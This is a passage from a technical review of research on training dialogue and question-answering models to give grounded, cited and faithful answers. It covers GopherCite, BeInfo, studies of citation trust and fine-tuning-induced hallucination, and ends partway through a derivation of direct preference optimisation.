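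Training the largest model for quality and safety alone raised groundedness by 10 points, and also training it to search added only 5 more. Each model made claims in roughly 600 replies, so chance could almost account for the 5-point gap. The 12-point rise in informativeness from search is much less likely to be due to chance.

Learning to search lowered the largest model's sensibleness score by half a point and slightly raised its other two quality scores, so it seems to have had little effect on overall quality. However, the quality scores come from a separate set of 1,477 short conversations, while the groundedness scores come from 784 turns of Wizard of Wikipedia, so Thoppilan and colleagues don't show whether the replies that relied on a search read any worse than the rest.

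Usefulness rose along with support. When LaMDA played Mount Everest and answered questions about itself, raters found 65% of the fine-tuned model's replies helpful, compared with 18% without fine-tuning. About 30% of the fine-tuned model's replies still contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source. In another conversation, the model correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but two replies later it said he had brought back moon rocks.

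### GopherCite and the option to decline

DeepMind's GopherCite answers single questions rather than holding conversations. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. It reads pages from a Google search and gives an answer with a word-for-word quotation from one of them. The decoder can force the quotation to match the page exactly, which prevents made-up evidence, but the quotation can still be irrelevant or misleading.

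Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question in conversation, and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. An answer can pass either test and fail the other. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. A web page supported this claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

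The first stage of training was supervised, on answers that had passed both tests. Raters also chose between pairs of answers, and a smaller model learned from 33,242 of these pairs to predict their choices. This *reward model* gives each answer a score $R$. In the usual form of the method, the predicted probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a} + e^{R_b}}.$$

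Menick and colleagues used the scores in two ways. One was to have GopherCite write up to 64 answers and show only the highest-scoring one. The other was reinforcement learning, the usual name for training on a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. The percentages of answers that were both plausible and supported were:

| Method | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
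|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Answers and evidence that people had chosen scored 83.5% on the short questions. Each figure is based on only about 120 questions, with a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain on both sets. Selecting from many answers clearly helped more than changing the weights. But selection may have had a drawback, since the reinforcement learning model's answers to requests for explanations became less plausible as the number of candidates grew.

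GopherCite could also decline. If even the best answer scored below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers among those it gave rose from 80% to about 90% on short questions, and from 67% to about 80% on explanations. Per 100 questions, this works out roughly as follows:

| Questions | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
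|---|---|---|---|
| Short, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short, 70 attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, 70 attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On short questions, the system withheld 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. On explanations, it withheld 11 good answers and 19 bad ones. Declining at random would have withheld 24 good answers and 6 bad ones on short questions, so the reward model was a useful guide, but the loss of coverage was still large. The threshold moves the system along the frontier because it changes which answers users see without improving any of them. Later abstention training tries to teach the model itself when to decline.

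Well-supported answers were also often untrue. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of one GopherCite version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. Plain Gopher, without search, scored higher on truth, at 31.0%, partly because it gave informative answers less often (82.2% versus 96.9%). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer would have been hard to support, since few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings.

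### Support and perceived usefulness pull apart

Raters compared GopherCite's answers with popular human answers on Reddit, and their preferences often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content. If people reward structure more than supporting evidence, training on their preferences could teach a model to write answers that seem reliable but aren't.

Researchers looked for a conflict between fluency and support in PaLM itself, a Google language model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They did no fine-tuning and varied only the model's size, its input and the randomness of its word choice, using 100 information-seeking conversations. They used automatic measures to judge whether a reply made sense and whether the evidence supported it.

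When the right evidence was supplied, larger models and less random word choice raised the combined score on the two measures. The measures conflicted when input space was limited. As evidence displaced earlier turns of the conversation, replies became better supported but made less sense. Chawla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deleted words from either the evidence or the conversation. Supplying more search results could have the same effect. Choosing the best of several replies from the smallest model raised its combined score to that of single replies from the largest.

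*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) studied four commercial products that answered questions with citations, using 1,450 single queries for each. Annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5 before reading the pages it cited. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence.

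| Product | Fluency | Perceived usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

On average, citations fully supported about half of the sentences (51.5%), although annotators found the answers fluent and useful. Citation precision correlated negatively with perceived usefulness (−0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from sources causes this. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but the answer was little help.

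The explanation is plausible, but −0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from four pairs of averages, and a correlation across so few points has to reach about 0.95 in magnitude before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The usefulness scores span only 0.28 points. The products also differed in their models, their search systems and how often they declined to answer (NeevaAI on 22.7% of queries, the others on fewer than 0.5%). Liu and colleagues write that the more helpful responses are often those with inaccurate citations, but a pattern across products needn't hold for individual answers and doesn't predict what fine-tuning would do to any one product. Training LaMDA raised both support and helpfulness.

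Citations remain unreliable in newer systems. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. Differences between the five companies behind the models explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, which is another reason not to treat a comparison of products as a comparison of training methods. Popular Science reports a May 2026 study in which the citations in Google's AI Overviews failed to support 11% of results.

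### Fine-tuned and faithful, but less popular

Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, came closer to measuring the effect of fine-tuning in multi-turn conversations. They gave two models passages from the same search program. FiD was fine-tuned on human replies in similar conversations, while GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, had no extra training for the task. Two annotators judged 500 replies from each system, counting a reply as faithful only if the source supported it and it answered the question.

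In a separate test, crowdworkers saw the source passage and two replies, one of them always FiD's, and could choose either, both or neither.

| Reply from | Average words | Faithful | Chosen | FiD chosen instead or as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 9.1 | 57.8% | – | – |
| GPT-3 with passages | 24.4 | 39.6% | 70% | 33% |
| GPT-3 without passages | 20.1 | 22.0% | 45% | 43% |
| People | 11.2 | 93.0% | 74% | 46% |

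The fine-tuned model was more faithful than GPT-3 given passages but much less popular, and 48% of the GPT-3 replies that people chose were unfaithful. Chiesurin and colleagues conclude that people preferred unfaithful replies to faithful ones, but their figures suggest a milder conclusion. About 60% of all GPT-3's replies were unfaithful, so if the preference test had a similar mix, people chose the faithful ones more often than chance would predict. The same is true of FiD, whose replies were unfaithful 42% of the time overall but only about 15% of the time when people chose them over GPT-3's.

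The human replies were nearly as short as FiD's, and most were also sentence fragments, but people chose them far more often. People seem to have valued both support and a full conversational style, and GPT-3's style made up for many of its errors. FiD's terse style came from the replies it was trained on. As with FaithDial, the style of the training examples mattered a great deal, and faithfulness did not require FiD to be terse.

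In a follow-up experiment, Chiesurin and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by editing faithful replies into pairs that differed in one feature, with 15 pairs per feature. People trusted replies that repeated the question's words more often than replies that didn't (58% versus 32%), and complete sentences more often than fragments (66% versus 26%). They also preferred replies without pronouns. A hotel guest who asks about Sunday breakfast would probably trust "Breakfast on Sunday is from 8 to 11" more than "8 to 11", although the two are equally faithful.

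### User studies since 2025

Citations can similarly raise trust whether or not they support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found, in a randomised experiment with a representative US sample, that links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented. Because the researchers controlled what people saw, both experiments are good evidence that citations themselves increase trust.

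The pattern also appears among people asking their own questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes comparing pairs of answers from 13 systems with web search. They estimated how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of winning, using the same kind of formula as GopherCite's reward model. They also used a language model to check whether each citation supported its claim in about 800 conversations.

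Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. If two answers were otherwise equal, one extra unit of supporting citations on the study's normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%, and one extra unit of irrelevant citations would raise it almost as much. Longer answers also won more often. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so part of the effect may come from another trait that answers with many citations share.

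Sources mislead people in some studies but not in others. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources can only have this effect if people read them or notice that they don't fit the answer.

The newest study, from August 2026, concerns people who are well placed to notice. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices that researchers had made between pairs of answers to scientific questions, and another 169 choices by annotators with or working towards doctorates. Both groups had access to the cited sources. The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, measured as

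$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations of one paper score 0, and one citation each of four papers scores 2. The analysis also adjusted for length and content.

In the larger set, an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, but one with more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. Length had no clear effect. In the smaller set, the diversity and number of citations had effects in the same directions, and annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

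Miroyan and colleagues found the opposite for the number of citations. The experts' access to sources may explain the difference, but so may their training or the kind of question. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the citations supported the claims, so their results show that experts don't reward a long list of references for its own sake, but not that experts catch unsupported statements.

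Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four language models, because such models often replace human raters in collecting preference data. None of the models could open the sources. In the larger set, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the experts did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, and two strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, penalised additional citations by 12.8 points. A system trained on these judgements could learn very different citation habits depending on which model judged the answers.

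## 2023–2026: training with distractor passages and clarifying replies

LaMDA and GopherCite needed very large models and thousands of human judgements. In 2023 PolyAI, a London company whose dialogue systems talk to real customers, tried a cheaper method, BeInfo. Razumovskaia and colleagues fine-tuned models with at most 3 billion weights on public conversations. They left most of the replies unchanged, but added irrelevant source passages to every example and removed the useful passage from some.

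### How BeInfo builds its examples

BeInfo targets two behaviours. *Selectivity* means using the right part of the source. *Response adequacy* means answering when the source has the answer and, when it doesn't, saying so or asking for clarification.

Each training example contains the passage that supports the reply and four *distractors*, which are passages picked at random from the same collection. The hotel's breakfast page might come with pages about the pool, parking, dogs and late check-out. The model still has to produce the original reply, which is meant to teach it to find the breakfast page among the five.

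To teach adequacy, Razumovskaia and colleagues add 10% more dialogues in which all five passages are random. The target reply for these dialogues is always "Could you please clarify or rephrase the query?" Training uses the ordinary word-by-word loss, with no second model or special procedure for choosing words.

The fixed sentence asking the user to rephrase is an odd thing to teach. If a guest asks about parking and the hotel's pages don't mention it, rephrasing won't help, and the guest doesn't learn that the information is missing. Dziri and colleagues told FaithDial's editors to admit ignorance and then offer what the passage does contain, which is more helpful. FaithDial is one of BeInfo's training sets, so a model trained with BeInfo is trained on both kinds of reply. The published results don't show how often it uses each.

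The other main training set is TopiOCQA, a collection of conversational questions about Wikipedia in which the topic changes along the way. Most of the experiments use Flan-T5 with 250 million, 780 million or 3 billion weights. One uses Tk-Instruct, another 3-billion-weight model that can already follow instructions. There are three training regimes:

- *General-only* training uses FaithDial and TopiOCQA, and the model then goes straight to a new task.
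- *Task-only* training uses examples from the task itself, with distractors added.
- *Full* training does the general stage first and the task stage second.

### Transfer to unfamiliar conversations

DoQA contains conversations about cooking, travel and films. Razumovskaia and colleagues tested general-only models on DoQA without training them on it. In the table, BLEU and ROUGE measure similarity to the human reply, and K-BERTScore measures similarity to the source.

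| Flan-T5 weights | BLEU | ROUGE | K-BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 22.89 → 22.76 | 34.46 → 34.04 | 67.75 → 77.55 |
| 780 million | 26.16 → 26.34 | 39.57 → 38.55 | 71.38 → 75.55 |
| 3 billion | 28.66 → 26.65 | 41.99 → 39.39 | 67.21 → 80.19 |

At face value, the largest model's replies became much more faithful and slightly less similar to the human replies, while the smaller models lost about one ROUGE point or less.

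However, K-BERTScore is weak evidence of faithfulness. K-Precision agreed better with human judgements in Adlakha and colleagues' comparison. DoQA's human replies score 52.48, lower than every model in the table, although nearly 98% of their words come from the source. The version used here also rewards a reply for covering more of the source, so a person who picks out the one relevant sentence scores lower than a model that repeats the whole paragraph. Some of the rise to 80.19 therefore probably comes from longer copying.

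The K-Precision figures are stranger. On DoQA, all three models rise to exactly 100. The appendix breaks the scores down by topic, and all three models already score exactly 100 on cooking and travel before training. The whole increase comes from films, where they start at 69.70 (23/33), 81.58 (31/38) and 82.35 (14/17). In a test on FaithDial, the entries are 0, 0, 6.67 (1/15), 6.67 (1/15), 27.78 (5/18) and 100.

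Averages over thousands of replies aren't such simple fractions, and an average of 0 would mean that no reply shared a single word with its source. The entries look more like medians or scores for single replies. Elsewhere in the same paper, K-Precision ranges from 66 to 84. The rise to 100 on DoQA shouldn't count as an average gain. If the figures are medians, a score of 100 means that at least half of the replies contained only words from the source.

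Training in the opposite direction gave mixed results. After training on DoQA's 4,612 turns, the largest model improved on FaithDial by every measure, with ROUGE rising from 22.21 to 30.76 and K-BERTScore from 65.52 to 88.50. FaithDial's human replies score 67.31 on K-BERTScore, so copying probably again explains part of the gain. Razumovskaia and colleagues describe the trend on TopiOCQA as similar, but the results in their appendix don't support this. At every model size, K-BERTScore changed by less than a point and ROUGE fell, by 12 points for the smallest model.

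The effect also depends on the starting model. On DoQA's travel conversations, general-only training raised Tk-Instruct's ROUGE from 31.60 to 42.56 and barely changed its K-BERTScore. For the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the same training lowered ROUGE from 41.68 to 36.22 and raised K-BERTScore by 15 points. The training seems to have mainly taught Tk-Instruct how to answer and Flan-T5 to stay close to the passage.

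It is also unclear how much the distractors contributed. The DoQA tests apparently compare BeInfo with models that had no dialogue tuning, so ordinary tuning on the same conversations might have done as well. The first version of the paper has one comparison with ordinary tuning, which a later version leaves out. Razumovskaia and colleagues trained and tested the smallest Flan-T5 on FaithDial, and BeInfo brought no measurable gain. Ordinary tuning gave a K-BERTScore of 78.46 and a K-Precision of 66.79, while BeInfo gave 77.41 and 66.32. BLEU was the same to within 0.02. Elastic Weight Removal had raised K-BERTScore by 0.8 in Daheim and colleagues' own runs.

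### Forgetting after further tuning

A company that starts from a general BeInfo model will usually tune it again on its own conversations. Further tuning can make a model lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To check for this, Razumovskaia and colleagues tuned a BeInfo model further on FaithDial and tested it on TopiOCQA:

| Training | ROUGE | K-BERTScore | K-Precision |
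|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial only | 41.71 | 64.80 | 73.38 |
| FaithDial and TopiOCQA | 69.57 | 72.24 | 81.24 |
| Both, then FaithDial again | 55.85 | 74.18 | 79.63 |
| TopiOCQA only | 68.64 | 73.38 | 83.63 |

The extra tuning on FaithDial lowered ROUGE scores, probably because it changed the style of the replies. The replies were still much closer to the source than those of the model that was never trained on TopiOCQA.

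This is an easy test of forgetting, because the model had already trained on both collections and the second round of tuning only changed the balance between them. A harder test would tune the model on new data, such as hotel conversations, and then check whether it still asks for clarification when all five passages are useless.

Average scores can also hide forgetting. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, studied models that check claims made in dialogue. Fine-tuning raised the models' average score in all 18 comparisons, but they misjudged some claims they had judged correctly before tuning. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, these newly misjudged claims were more sensitive to the supplied text than the claims the models still judged correctly.

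### The hotel study

The most realistic test of BeInfo used the 200 real hotel conversations. For the task-specific stage, Razumovskaia and colleagues collected 2,000 more examples from the same system and had GPT-4 write the replies. GPT-4 then scored every system's replies from 0 to 6, and two people scored three of the systems on the same scale.

| System | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
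| GPT-4 | 4.63 | – |
| Falcon-40B, a larger open model | 3.60 | – |
| Flan-T5 3B, untuned | 3.55 | – |
| Flan-T5 3B, general-only | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Flan-T5 3B, task-only | 4.46 | 4.62 |
| Flan-T5 3B, full | 4.81 | 4.95 |

The scale is meant to measure faithfulness, but it mixes in usefulness:

| Score | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| 6 | Only the information the user asked for |
| 5 | That information, plus relevant extras |
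| 4 | A generic reply, a follow-up question or a request for clarification |
| 3 | The information the user asked for, plus irrelevant extras |
| 2 | A transfer to the right department |
| 1 | Other information, but not what the user asked for |
| 0 | Unsupported information, or a transfer to the wrong department |

The full reply about Sunday breakfast would score 6, the declining one 4, the thin one 1 and the invented one 0. The declining reply gets a 4 even though the page has the answer, so the scale can't detect over-abstention. A system that answered every question with BeInfo's fixed sentence would average 4, higher than Falcon-40B, the untuned Flan-T5 and the general-only model.

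This makes the distribution of scores more informative than the averages. The task-only model rarely gave wrong facts, but most of its replies scored 4, meaning they were safe but often unhelpful. The general-only model and GPT-4 mostly scored either 6 or 0. (If a model scores only 0, 4 or 6 and averages 3.98, at most about a third of its replies can be zeros.) The full model had the fewest zeros and still had many sixes. Apparently, it learned from general training how to find the answer and from the hotel examples when not to give one.

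That is an improvement on both the other regimes, and the human scores rank the three in the same order. The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable, because GPT-4 generated the training replies and judged the results as well as being one of the models compared, and its scores correlated only moderately with the human ones (0.52). According to the paper's abstract, the tuned models surpass much larger ones on both automatic and human measures, but the human raters scored only the three BeInfo models, so the win over GPT-4 depends entirely on GPT-4's own scores.

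BeInfo also affected how much models copied from the source. Razumovskaia and colleagues chose FaithDial and TopiOCQA partly because their replies restate the source, and expected that training on them wouldn't teach a model to copy. But general-only training increased copying, as measured by density. TopiOCQA may be the reason, since about 81% of the words in its replies also occur in the source, compared with 46% in FaithDial. Tuning on the hotel examples reduced copying, and the full model was roughly level with GPT-4 on copying and closeness to the source. As with FaithDial, the model's writing style seems to have come from the replies it was trained on.

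### Distractors that actually distract

Razumovskaia and colleagues picked their distractors at random and didn't test other kinds or numbers. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that random passages don't hurt a model's answers at all, while passages on a related subject do. A search system returns related passages, so a real hotel assistant is more likely to be given the breakfast hours of the chain's other hotel than a page about dogs. It is doubtful whether a model trained to reject only unrelated passages will abstain in such cases.

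To measure how misleading a passage $p$ is for a question $q$, Amiraz and colleagues instruct a model to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that it fails to abstain:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

Some candidate distractor passages came from search, and a language model wrote others. The model-written passages might discuss a related topic, describe a hypothetical case, deny a wrong answer or state one tentatively. For example, on the question of which film has the song "On the Road Again", one passage connected the song with *Honeysuckle Rose*, the right answer, and another called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

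Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 alongside the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in seven models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Stronger search systems made the problem worse because the irrelevant passages they returned were more misleading.

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 800 single questions with five passages each. In the hard version, half of the examples had one relevant passage and four strong distractors, and the other half had five strong distractors. These are the percentages of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from the same collection:

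| Training passages | No relevant passage | A relevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| Top search results | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| Top results after a second ranking | 19.9 | 63.2 |
| Hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 |

Training with hard distractors helped most when no passage was relevant, and lowered accuracy by about three points when one was. But in the training examples with no relevant passage, the target was the correct answer, which the model had to supply from memory. BeInfo also gives a model five irrelevant passages, but trains it to ask for clarification. The 11-point gain is therefore in factuality, and a hotel that wants answers only from its own pages would count those extra answers as unfaithful. The published accuracies also suggest that about 70% of the ordinary training examples had a relevant passage, compared with half of the hard ones, which could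 account for part of the difference in results.

Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PrismRAG*, made near-misses from the correct passage itself. A language model changed the names, places or dates that mattered, and reworded the question so that either passage seemed to answer it. A second prompt rated how confusing the result was, and the researchers kept only examples that scored at least 4 out of 5. They combined these with training in planning and reasoning, and applied both to Llama-3.1-70B. On 643 single questions with web pages, the results were:

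| Training | Accurate | Hallucinated | Missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 24.9% | 16.0% |
| Distractors | 59.3% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Reasoning | 62.4% | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 22.9% | 15.1% |

The original labels of the two middle rows could also mean that the component was left out, but only the reading given here fits the paper's discussion. On that reading, distractor training alone turned a few hallucinations into missing answers and left the number of accurate answers unchanged, which is movement along the frontier. The shift was only about eleven questions, so it could be due to chance. The combination improved all three columns slightly.

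Kachuee and colleagues report that accuracy minus hallucination rose from 78.4 to 83.8 on average across twelve test sets, but fell from 83 to 71 on a set of financial questions. Training the same model directly on the final answers, without distractors or reasoning, lowered the average to 73.1. BeInfo also trains directly on the replies, but its models were much smaller and weaker to begin with. The drop to 73.1 suggests that its method may not carry over to a strong model.

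*Finetune-RAG* (2025) used a simpler design, with one correct and one misleading passage in each example. It reports better factual accuracy with no loss of helpfulness, relevance or depth. However, it treats hallucination as either present or absent, so it misses partly wrong answers.

### Asking a better question

BeInfo's fixed reply leaves the user to resolve the problem. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), on customer questions about products, also trained on examples whose document lacked the answer, but the target was an "I don't know" reply fitted to the question. This also lowered hallucination. A fitted reply such as "I can't find anything about parking on our pages" at least tells a guest that asking again won't help.

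Clarification makes more sense when the source has several possible answers. If a hotel's pages list different breakfast hours for weekdays and weekends, its assistant could respond to "When is breakfast?" by asking which the guest means. It shouldn't ask whether the guest wants the vegan menu if no page mentions one. *RAC* trains a search assistant to ask clarifying questions that the source supports.

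The training starts from Llama-3.1-8B and has two stages. In the first, the model learns to write a human-approved or reference question from the user's query and the retrieved passages. The second uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model favour that question over an unsupported one. To write the unsupported question, a program switches at random, word by word, between a model that is given the passages and one that is given only the query. The result reads like a real clarifying question but may offer something the passages don't contain. When the researchers used the raw base model to write the unsupported questions instead, many didn't look like clarifying questions, and the training worked less well. As with distractors, a model seems to learn more from unsupported questions that are hard to reject.

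The next table compares the model before and after the DPO stage on four test sets. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference question, and AlignScore uses an inference model to estimate support. GPT-4 also compared the two models' questions for faithfulness.

| Test set | ROUGE-L | AlignScore | GPT-4 preferred after / tie / before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qulac | 33.14 → 32.42 | 79.14 → 81.73 | 29% / 51% / 21% |
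| ClariQ | 36.25 → 35.52 | 51.32 → 52.41 | 28% / 49% / 23% |
| PaQa | 46.83 → 45.26 | 43.36 → 45.75 | 36% / 30% / 33% |
| CambigNQ | 36.66 → 35.47 | 47.62 → 49.95 | 16% / 72% / 12% |

Support rose by one to three points, and overlap with the reference fell by about one point. Lower overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse questions, since a good question can differ from the reference, but nobody asked people whether the questions had become less natural. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the later model in 52% to 59% of cases, though the difference on PaQa wasn't statistically significant.

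Giving the model passages at all made a larger difference. On ClariQ, a model that saw only the query had a ROUGE-L of 28.68, compared with 36.25 for the supervised model with passages. Random passages gave results close to those of the query-only model. However, the researchers found passages for ClariQ and Qulac by searching with a query rewritten to include the reference question. If they did this for the test examples too, the passages contained hints about the question the model was supposed to ask.

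*RAC* also assumes that the conversation has only one turn and that every query is ambiguous, so its model learns what to ask but not whether a question is needed. BeInfo's task-only model shows how easily a system can default to asking questions when it should answer.

### Multi-turn conversations in 2026

Much of the recent work on distractors uses single questions, but several studies from 2026 use longer conversations. *MTRAG-UN* (2026) adds conversations about banking and telecoms to the test set of Katsis and colleagues. It focuses on questions that have no answer in the source, leave out necessary details or make sense only given earlier turns. Current models still struggle with all of these, so BeInfo's two target behaviours remain unsolved in conversation.

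The SemEval-2026 Task 8 competition gave systems a conversation and its reference passages and asked for the next reply. One entry, *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), uses a judge model to choose among replies from an ensemble of models, much as GopherCite chose among its candidates. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that mostly avoided unsupported statements, even on questions without a full answer, but didn't always acknowledge that something was missing, which suggests that a system can be faithful without being adequate in BeInfo's sense.

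A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that fine-tuning succeeded. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) trained models in stages to answer in English and Hindi with citations. Hallucination, as measured by an automatic inference check, fell to 0% in two Flan-T5 models, and from 7.8% to 1.0% in Mistral-7B after the second stage (1.4% after the third). Llama-3.2-1B also hallucinated less, but its replies were noncommittal, avoiding specific claims and not citing the passages.

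*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, a customer-support study from November 2026, had a related problem with its training data. The original replies came from human operators, who could look up customer records and internal information that the automated agent couldn't see. The researchers had these replies rewritten to fit the available evidence, as in FaithDial. They then combined them with examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the result. The tuned model had an intent match rate of 55.2%, significantly below its teacher's.

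The study doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests how rewriting could reduce content coverage. Suppose an operator told a guest, "Your rate includes breakfast, so you won't pay the 15 euros." The hotel's page supports only the price. A rewriter who removes the rest leaves "Breakfast costs 15 euros", which is faithful to the page but no longer answers the guest's question. The researchers checked each rewritten claim for support but did not separately check whether the answers were still useful.

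## 2023–2025: rewarding the share of true claims

Training on customer-service replies that draw on private records teaches a model to state things it can't look up. The same problem arises when a model is trained to answer from memory, because good human answers often contain facts the model never learned. From 2023, much of the research on fine-tuning moved to this setting. Models typically get a single request for a long answer, such as a biography, and researchers check the answer's claims against Wikipedia or the web. The results therefore concern factuality rather than faithfulness, and they don't come from conversations.

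Training also moved from having models imitate finished replies to having them learn from scores for their own replies, usually based on the share of claims that are true. A hotel could use the same methods, checking claims against its own pages.

### Facts the model can't recall

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning includes facts that are new to the model. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions with one right answer, such as where Paris is. To find out what the model could already recall, they collected 170 answers to each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for about 36% of the facts.

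They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all and gave more wrong answers on the test. A simple formula fits the results well:

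$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the training set. With a set that is half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half as well, it should score 36.4%.

The damage was much worse when every training fact was unknown. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. But training on facts the model recalled some of the time gave higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training only on facts it always recalled (40.5%).

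Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that fine-tuning causes hallucinations because new facts interfere with similar old ones. In their version of the experiment, a small Qwen model's accuracy on facts it could already recall peaked at 93% and then fell by 15 points as it learned new ones. They also trained it on made-up facts. When these were about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities. When random codes replaced the names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This suggests that the problem is not, as is commonly argued, a learned habit of answering with or without the knowledge, since such a habit should have done as much damage in both cases.

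Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalising the model when its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

A habit of guessing may matter more in long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of replies with the same prompts and the same number of refusals. The sets differed mainly in how many of their factual claims the model could recall beforehand. The model declined to write 214 of 500 biographies after training on claims it could recall, 13 when it could recall half of them, and 4 when it could recall none.

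### Learning from pairs of answers

One way to avoid training a model on unfamiliar facts is to have it write several answers and train it to prefer the most accurate. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). It starts from the formula used by GopherCite's reward model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. DPO calculates these scores from the probabilities of the model being trained, so it doesn't need a separate reward model as GopherCite did.

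The derivation begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward $r(x,y)$ for answers $y$ to questions $x$, minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

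$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is then

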